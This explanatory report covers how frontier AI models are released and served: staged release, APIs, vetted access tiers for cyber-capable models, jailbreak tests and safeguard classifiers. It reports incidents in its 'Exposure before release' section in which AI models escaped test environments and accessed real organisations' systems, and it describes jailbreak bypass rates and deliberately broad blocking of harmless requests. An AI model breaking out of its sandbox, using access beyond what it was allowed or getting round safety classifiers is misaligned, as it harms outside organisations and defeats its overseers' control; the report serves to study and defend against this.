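# Foundation models as deployed infrastructure: how APIs, assistants and enterprise tools changed the risks of frontier AI

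## How foundation models went from research releases to services

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a company or laboratory trains once on broad data and that people can then adapt or prompt for many different tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are the most familiar examples. The same model can translate a lease, explain a blood test, repair a computer program or draft a wedding speech, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model as one of the most capable models available to the public at the time, rather than a separate kind of AI.

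Until about 2020, a laboratory that trained a language model usually either published it for anyone to download or kept it private. Most companies with frontier models now keep them on servers and offer access through APIs, chat assistants and workplace tools, and other companies build products on top of them. This changes the risks in two ways. A company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and cut off users, and many people come to depend on that one company.

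### The path of one request

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a mathematical function that takes in a string of words and gives a probability for every word that might come next. (The units are actually tokens, chunks of text that each correspond to about three-quarters of an English word.) Software picks a likely word, adds it to the string and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The numbers inside the function are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them.

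Developers usually set the weights in two stages. Pre-training adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous corpus of text. Post-training adjusts them further so that the model responds well to questions and instructions, and typically includes training against harmful answers. The results of both stages are stored in the weights, which are very large files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, and may well undo the training against harmful answers.

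Suppose a passenger opens the chat window on an airline's website and asks to move a flight to Friday. The airline is the deployer, the company whose application runs on someone else's model. Its software sends the model the passenger's question preceded by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the passenger normally never sees, such as to discuss only bookings, be polite and promise no refunds. The software also sends the earlier messages in the conversation, because the model itself keeps no memory between requests, and may add a page of fare rules that it has looked up.

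The application sends this bundle to an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a hosted model. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, in this case the airline's. Unless the airline passes on some identifier, the provider (the company that develops the model and offers access to it) can't readily tell whether two questions came from the same passenger.

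The request may also go through a cloud company that resells access. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, lists among the launches a service for running agents on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI models. The cloud company then has its own contract with the deployer and possibly its own records of the traffic, and the model provider may know less about who is sending the requests.

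When the request arrives, the host's software may score it for signs of harm before running the model, then score the answer before returning it. The airline's application can check the answer again before displaying it. The passenger sees the reply a few seconds later in the airline's branding, often with nothing on the screen to show which model produced it.

When the provider runs the application itself, the product is an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the system prompt, holds the user's account and is responsible for the whole product, so provider and deployer are one company. The distinction between a provider's own application and another company's is becoming less clear. The same conference list from 赛博禅心 includes a sign-in scheme that lets people use their own ChatGPT allowance inside the products of 16 partner companies, so they are using another firm's application on an account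 with OpenAI.

An agent runs the same process in a loop. In the airline example, the model's first output might be an instruction to look up the booking instead of a reply to the passenger. The airline's software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next output might be a request for seats on Friday's flights, and the one after that an instruction to change the ticket. The passenger has typed one sentence, but the provider has received several requests and the airline's software has changed a booking in its database.

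### From withheld weights to a programming interface

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Given a few tries, it could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. MIT Technology Review reported that some other AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

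By May the experiment was called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time in between to see what people did with each. OpenAI released a model with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the larger versions in private. One partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that a little further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

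In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding deserves some caution, as OpenAI partly acknowledged when it said it could not be aware of every threat. A spammer who had downloaded one of the smaller models could run it on a private machine, and OpenAI would not have known unless the results surfaced in public. Each stage of the release was also irreversible. If the August model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have withheld the November one, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

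GPT-3, the next model, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not publish the weights. Instead, in June 2020, it opened an API with what it described as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). Developers could adapt the model to a task by showing it a few examples of the desired result, or by having it trained further on a dataset, without having a copy of it.

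OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over open release:

- Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and so expensive to run that few organisations beyond big companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller firms could afford to send requests.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It found it hard to predict what people would do with the models, so starting narrow and widening access over time "feels inherently safer" than a release it could not adjust afterwards.

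Only the last of these is about safety, and "feels" was a fair word, since the company had not yet run such a service. The point about cost implies that OpenAI expected hosting to give more people access to the model than publishing it would have. Hosting restricted what people could do with GPT-3 but also made it far easier to use.

OpenAI restricted the API tightly at first. It ran the API as a private beta and reviewed every application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who its end users would be and how the developer planned to address misuse. It reserved the right to end access for uses such as harassment, spam and deception. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts. This was an early case of structured access, in which people use a model under controlled conditions without receiving its weights.

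In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API, which tens of thousands of developers were already using. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start the same day. OpenAI (2021) credited progress on its safeguards, which by then included a free content filter, monitoring for misuse and continuing review of applications. The filters had known gaps, and OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Even so, OpenAI had begun to rely less on choosing customers in advance and more on checking how they used the API.

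### Assistants, then agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, to gather feedback on a model that people could talk to in ordinary dialogue (OpenAI, 2022). GPT-3 users had to write a pattern for the model to continue, but ChatGPT users could simply ask for what they wanted. As Afridi and colleagues point out, this opened the technology to people who knew nothing about writing prompts. ChatGPT was also close to the kind of application that had most worried OpenAI's reviewers in 2020, one that let anyone enter any text. OpenAI has since defended its general approach, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing gradually stronger models and learning from how people use them.

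ChatGPT had a million registered users within five days of its release. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI and had access to its internal data, count more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. At that point, users were sending 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

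Workplace use grew by a different route, as models became able to take in more material and operate other software. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at once, around 1,500 words. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI aimed at developers in 2025, could handle about a million tokens, enough for a large collection of code or company documents. Afridi and colleagues also conclude that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. GPT-5, for example, is a system made up of a fast model, a slower one for harder problems and a router that picks between them, so the provider's software may choose which model answers a question.

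AI services now commonly include agents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes "dots", always-on assistants that take on continuing responsibilities, so their owners don't have to type a request for each action. A dot might detect an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or detect that a television its owner bought has dropped in price and start a refund request once the owner approves. Individual subscribers can get dots on the Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI turns them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations.

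OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). More than 100 million users or seats are now paid for, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a company briefing. In February, OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying users, excluding business plans. It also had over 9 million paying business users that month, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so the total has probably grown by roughly 70% since then.

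Agents have grown faster from a much smaller base. Early in 2026, Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reported 1.6 million weekly users for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reported that by late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office tasks, had more than 35 million between them. Because the second figure covers both products, comparing the two overstates the growth of Codex alone.

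All these totals come from OpenAI, and the weekly figures count accounts and browsers rather than people. Chatterji and colleagues expect them to be somewhat higher than the number of distinct individuals, since one person may have two email addresses or two devices. The figures also leave out people who use a hosted model without opening ChatGPT, such as the airline's passenger.

### What changed when the model became a service

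Some developers still publish their models' weights. In a comment to a US government agency studying open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) said that publishing weights lets academics examine a model's internals, users run it on their own devices, and anyone modify it. OpenAI, which sells hosted access and so had a stake in the answer, argued for having both open weights and hosted access. The two arrangements give developers and users different kinds of control over a model.

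| | Published artefact | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the model | Anyone who downloads the weights and has the hardware and skill to run them | Account holders and deployers whom the provider admits, plus the deployers' own users, who need neither hardware nor skill |
| What the provider can see | Almost nothing after the download | Requests and answers on its servers, within the limits of its contracts and of what cloud partners pass on |
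| What the provider can alter or withdraw | Future versions only; existing copies stay as they are | The model, its filters and any customer's access, at any time |
| What the model is connected to | Whatever each holder builds around it; for GPT-2, usually just a text box | Web search, files, email, company databases and tools that take actions |
| How many people depend on it | Scattered users with separate copies | Potentially hundreds of millions, on a few shared systems |

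Each of these changes can lower some risks and raise others. A provider can refuse customers it distrusts, but a service that needs no expertise also admits people who could never have set up a model themselves, and anyone with a stolen API key can use the model as easily as the key's owner. A provider that can look at requests may notice a fraud ring, but it may also end up holding medical questions, legal drafts and trade secrets from millions of people, many of whom have never heard of the company.

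Because the provider controls the model centrally, it can fix a dangerous flaw for every user in an afternoon. A bad update spreads just as quickly and can change how a deployer's application behaves even though the deployer changed nothing. Connecting a model to other systems also brings both benefits and risks. An airline's assistant that can look up fare rules is less likely to invent them, but if it can also change bookings, a mistake or a malicious instruction can do more harm than a wrong answer would. Because so many people use the same few models, one good safeguard protects all of a model's users, but one outage can leave many unrelated businesses without a working product at the same time.

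## Deciding who gets which model

Once a company has trained a model, it has to decide who may use it and in what form. Publishing the weights and keeping the model secret are only the two extremes. A developer can also lend the model to a few research partners, put it behind a chat window, sell access through an API, or publish the weights while keeping the training data private. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options into six levels:

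- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the model. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
- **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- **Hosted.** People use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface such as ChatGPT.
- **API.** Other software can send requests too, and customers may be able to train the model further without holding a copy.
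- **Downloadable.** People can get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
- **Fully open.** Everything is public. More than a thousand researchers built the language model BLOOM on these terms.

Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, so she had some stake in openness. But it is hard to dispute her main trade-off, that models further down the list are easier for outsiders to study and audit but leave their developers less able to deal with misuse. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether to serve everybody or only selected people.

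Developers can't always enforce their choice of who gets a model. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model first and publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

### The argument for structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for the middle of this range. He noted that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts when run on the right computer. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked how much information to publish. Shevlane thought this could never work well, because any information that lets people use the model at all also lets them use it however they like.

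One of his examples is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Its replies were often offensive, so the researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The release could not generate replies on its own, but people who found substitute code online had full use of the model.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them the underlying information. Shevlane argued that this makes the model safer only if the developer restricts how people use it and stops them from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying it. He called the restrictions "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Others are procedural, such as vetting customers, limiting how many requests they can send, or closing the accounts of people who break the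 rules. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing illnesses could remove medical material from the training data or turn away customers who want to use it for diagnosis.

Shevlane's "modification and reproduction controls" protect these restrictions. Besides withholding the weights, the developer has to watch for people who query a hosted model enough to train an imitation on its answers. GPT-2's staged release therefore doesn't count as structured access for Shevlane. It was also imprecise, because withholding the larger models blocked harmless abilities along with risky ones.

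Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, don't fit neatly into this scheme. The user words a request so that the use controls fail, without altering or copying the model. A provider can formally meet both of Shevlane's requirements and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### One model under two names

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now provides an unusually clear example of structured access. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Ordinary paying customers can use Fable, but only those Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

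Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. When Fable's automatic checks flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the security requests generally go to Opus 4.8 and the biology requests to Opus 5. Vetted customers get Mythos with some of those checks relaxed for their field.

Anthropic arrived at this arrangement in stages. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Its staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

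Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who would get the model. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model.

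In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software would do. It estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly with safeguards it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had gone from serving "only a handful of organizations" to releasing a public version in under three months.

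Testing supported the decision. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) in more than 1,000 hours. But in the same announcement, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

Anthropic also admitted that it had made the safeguards broader than it wanted in order to release Fable sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate probably varied a great deal between users, because at launch Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, which a biologist would make far more often than a lawyer.

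### Who gets past the safeguards

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos through a three-tier scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The original Glasswing members are moving into the highest tier.

| | Who can apply | What they may do | Main checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to attacks, analyse malware, confirm reported flaws | Proof of identity; decision usually within two days; no default limit on users |
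| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Break into systems with the owner's permission, write working attack code | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos on behalf of clients has to apply again for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

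Clients without direct access to a model can still benefit from it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Somebody who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do this. Anthropic's code-scanning product therefore runs Mythos in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Shevlane described an earlier, more limited example in 2022, a chatbot built on GPT-3 that would answer only mathematics questions.

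To reach the Red Team tier, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar document. These are sensible ways to establish that a firm exists and does the work it claims to do. They reveal less about whether one of its 75 users will misuse the model, and applicants vouch for many of their own security controls. So Anthropic also requires monitoring and can withdraw access at any time.

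Access restrictions can also fail. Within days of the April launch, Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). Solaiman had warned in 2023 that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share their logins. A provider that hosts its model can at least cut off unauthorized users, which Stability AI could not do once it had lost control of the weights.

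### OpenAI's trusted access and its "Critical" model

In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI widened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave more powerful tools to users who went through more verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as responding to similar risks by trying to get its tools to more defenders.

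OpenAI's current scheme has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Only organisations can normally get Daybreak Red, which covers authorised attacks and can lead to access to specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI bars customers from reselling either kind of access or building it into products for outsiders, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them and a user turns them on for a particular request.

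The two companies have since moved closer together, and in one respect they have changed places. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals from several models, but the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation with Daybreak Red. The comparison is rough because the tiers don't permit exactly the same work.

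OpenAI became stricter as its models became better at hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" threshold, above which OpenAI won't deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Above the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

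- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to cross this threshold. In one expert-led test the model built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

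OpenAI can therefore release a "Critical" model to the public if it is satisfied with the protections. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other layers of defence to catch it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged the result. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who can reject its recommendations and are overseen by a committee of the board.

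### Open weights and the limits of restriction

Advocates of open weights object that a handful of companies both sell the best tools and choose which banks, utilities and researchers get them. Solaiman adds that these companies are often based in Western countries while people use their models all over the world, so their views about acceptable content also affect users elsewhere. Secrecy also hampers outside research, since a user of a hosted model can usually only send requests and see the answers.

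Shevlane had two replies about power. The first is that publishing weights gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. To give the public a say, governments or independent bodies have to set rules for access, and these are harder to enforce once weights are published. The second is that powerful people often gain the most from a freely available technology. For example, making handcuffs easy to buy did not spread the power of arrest more evenly, and employees can't simply use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

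These replies don't answer the whole objection. People may want their own copy of a model because they fear being cut off, even if they don't want to make rules for others. Government involvement can also shift control over access without spreading it widely. The US government now helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, which gives American voters some indirect influence but a hospital in Nairobi none. Shevlane suggested that providers could run outside researchers' analysis tools on their private models and send back the results. That would help, but the researchers would still need the provider's permission.

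Blocking attack code in Fable protects people only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable model without the block. A determined attacker can then download that model, and the block mostly inconveniences honest users. Large models still need expensive hardware, which may stop a casual attacker but probably won't stop a criminal group that can rent it. A somewhat weaker open-weight model only partly undoes the restriction, because the provider still controls access to whatever its own model does better.

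Restrictions therefore mainly delay the spread of these capabilities, and perhaps not for long. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark has just passed. OpenAI took only three months to release Astra, though with safeguards. Rivals may also catch up faster by training on a leading model's answers.

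The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. By June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them, so the number found overstates the progress. A few months can still make a lasting difference in cybersecurity, because attackers can't use a flaw in a system after its owner has fixed it. The same delay might achieve less in biology, where there are fewer quick fixes.

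### Learning from release

OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its policy of learning from each release before releasing a stronger model, by arguing that laboratory tests miss some problems. Testers can check only for problems they have thought of, while millions of users have purposes and combine requests in ways that nobody in the laboratory imagined.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos partly supports the argument. In April it planned to introduce its new cyber safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model first, so that it could refine them on a model that posed less risk. After Fable 5's launch it also updated the biology safeguards, which substantially reduced false alarms.

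The reply is that the company learns the lesson while other people bear the harm. Sometimes the harm is small. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that its new monitoring might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action, but that a task running through the API would stop. Those customers can complain or leave, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to take part and may not know that a model was involved.

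The case for iterative deployment is strongest when failures are small, visible and reversible, as when a provider tests safeguards on a weaker model first. Iterative deployment is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone cause a disaster, because withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

### Exposure before release

A model's first users are usually the staff of the company that made it, and their use can serve as a small-scale form of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

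Outsiders can still be harmed at this stage. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a hacking exercise. The models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another had never been released. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but those safeguards were not in place during the test.

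The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, the models did have internet access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among 141,006. The earliest was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

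Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. Testers will often need to do this, so a model can be at its most dangerous before any customer has used it. Safety at that point depends on whether the test environment is really isolated and whether anyone is watching, not on the rules about who may buy Mythos.

OpenAI has since added controls at these earlier stages. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. If OpenAI's teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Managing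 frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

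## Filters that check each request

Vetting can't prevent all misuse, and most users of a public model are never vetted, so providers also check each request while the model is answering it. Several checks usually run on the same request, and each adds some cost or turns away some legitimate users.

### What each check covers

During post-training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests. These refusals add almost nothing to computing costs because the model has to process the whole conversation anyway. They work well against plainly worded requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, tested in seven languages with the extra safeguards off, avoided helping with 97.1% of harmful prompts. It refused only 0.03% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

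A system prompt, the standing instructions an app gives a model, can make the model more cautious. Adding the one from Anthropic's chat app cut Fable 5's rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 1.5% but raised its rate of refusing harmless prompts from 0.01% to 0.49%.

Refusal training is much weaker against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusal training alone stopped only 14% of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

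Providers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate automated systems that score requests or answers for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes an input classifier that reads the prompt and an output classifier that reads the answer as it appears. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can still watch an answer appear word by word because the software doesn't have to hold it back until the end.

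Both classifiers are language models. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The output classifier in this design did not receive the user's question, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that scored the question and answer together and cost about 50% more to run.

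They offset the extra computation with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. In their worked example, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage checks only whether the conversation is about biology.

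When a check flags a request, the provider can refuse it or, as with Fable 5, pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic's apps reroute flagged requests automatically and notify the user. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the deployer has opted into a fallback model. Rerouting makes a false alarm less annoying, since the user still gets an answer, but it also gives someone with bad intentions whatever help the weaker model will provide.

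### Anthropic's published results

Anthropic tested two versions of its 2025 classifiers, so its best-known figures do not all come from the same system. It tested the first version, a prototype, by giving outsiders ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get Claude to answer all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

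Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on the 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

Human attackers can adapt after a failed attempt, unlike a fixed set of test prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood their attacks for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight of the challenge's questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

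The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They paid people to look for serious bypasses, meaning attacks that got at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

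| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

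The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1% for the final design, down from 23.7%. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design's rate at 0.073%, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third.

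There is less evidence that the final design is also harder to break. Testers found one serious bypass in about 1,700 hours, and at the rate for the design in the row above, they would have expected to find one or two. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got all eight questions answered under either design, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

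### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives one billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 990 correct flags and about one million false alarms each day.

The classifier flags 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also flags about one million harmless ones. So only about one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly.

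Catching more harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, since a classifier that caught every one would add only ten correct flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about one flag in a hundred would then be correct.

Automatic blocking can still make sense at these rates. A million wrong blocks a day would annoy many people, but that is one request in a thousand, and each person loses one answer or gets one from a weaker model. Automatically closing accounts or calling the police after a single flag would be indefensible, because nearly everyone affected would be innocent.

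It would be impractical for people to review every flag. At one minute per flag, the provider would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days, and each would see a harmful request roughly once every two days. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms would probably start to miss the real ones.

Appeals have a similar problem. If 1% of the wrongly flagged users appealed, the provider would receive 10,000 appeals a day from them, and the people behind the 990 harmful requests could appeal too. Rereading a request often won't show whether it was wrongly flagged, because a security engineer and a criminal may type the same sentence. The reviewer needs to know who is asking, which trusted-access schemes try to establish in advance.

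A second automatic check can reduce the number of flagged requests before a person reviews them. Suppose it keeps 99% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. About 980 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests would remain, so one flag in eleven would be correct. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers overlapped with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better.

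### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

The 0.05% refusal rate came from classifiers that covered only the most dangerous weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover much broader subjects, including most of offensive cybersecurity, so they interrupt harmless work more often.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised or borderline requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

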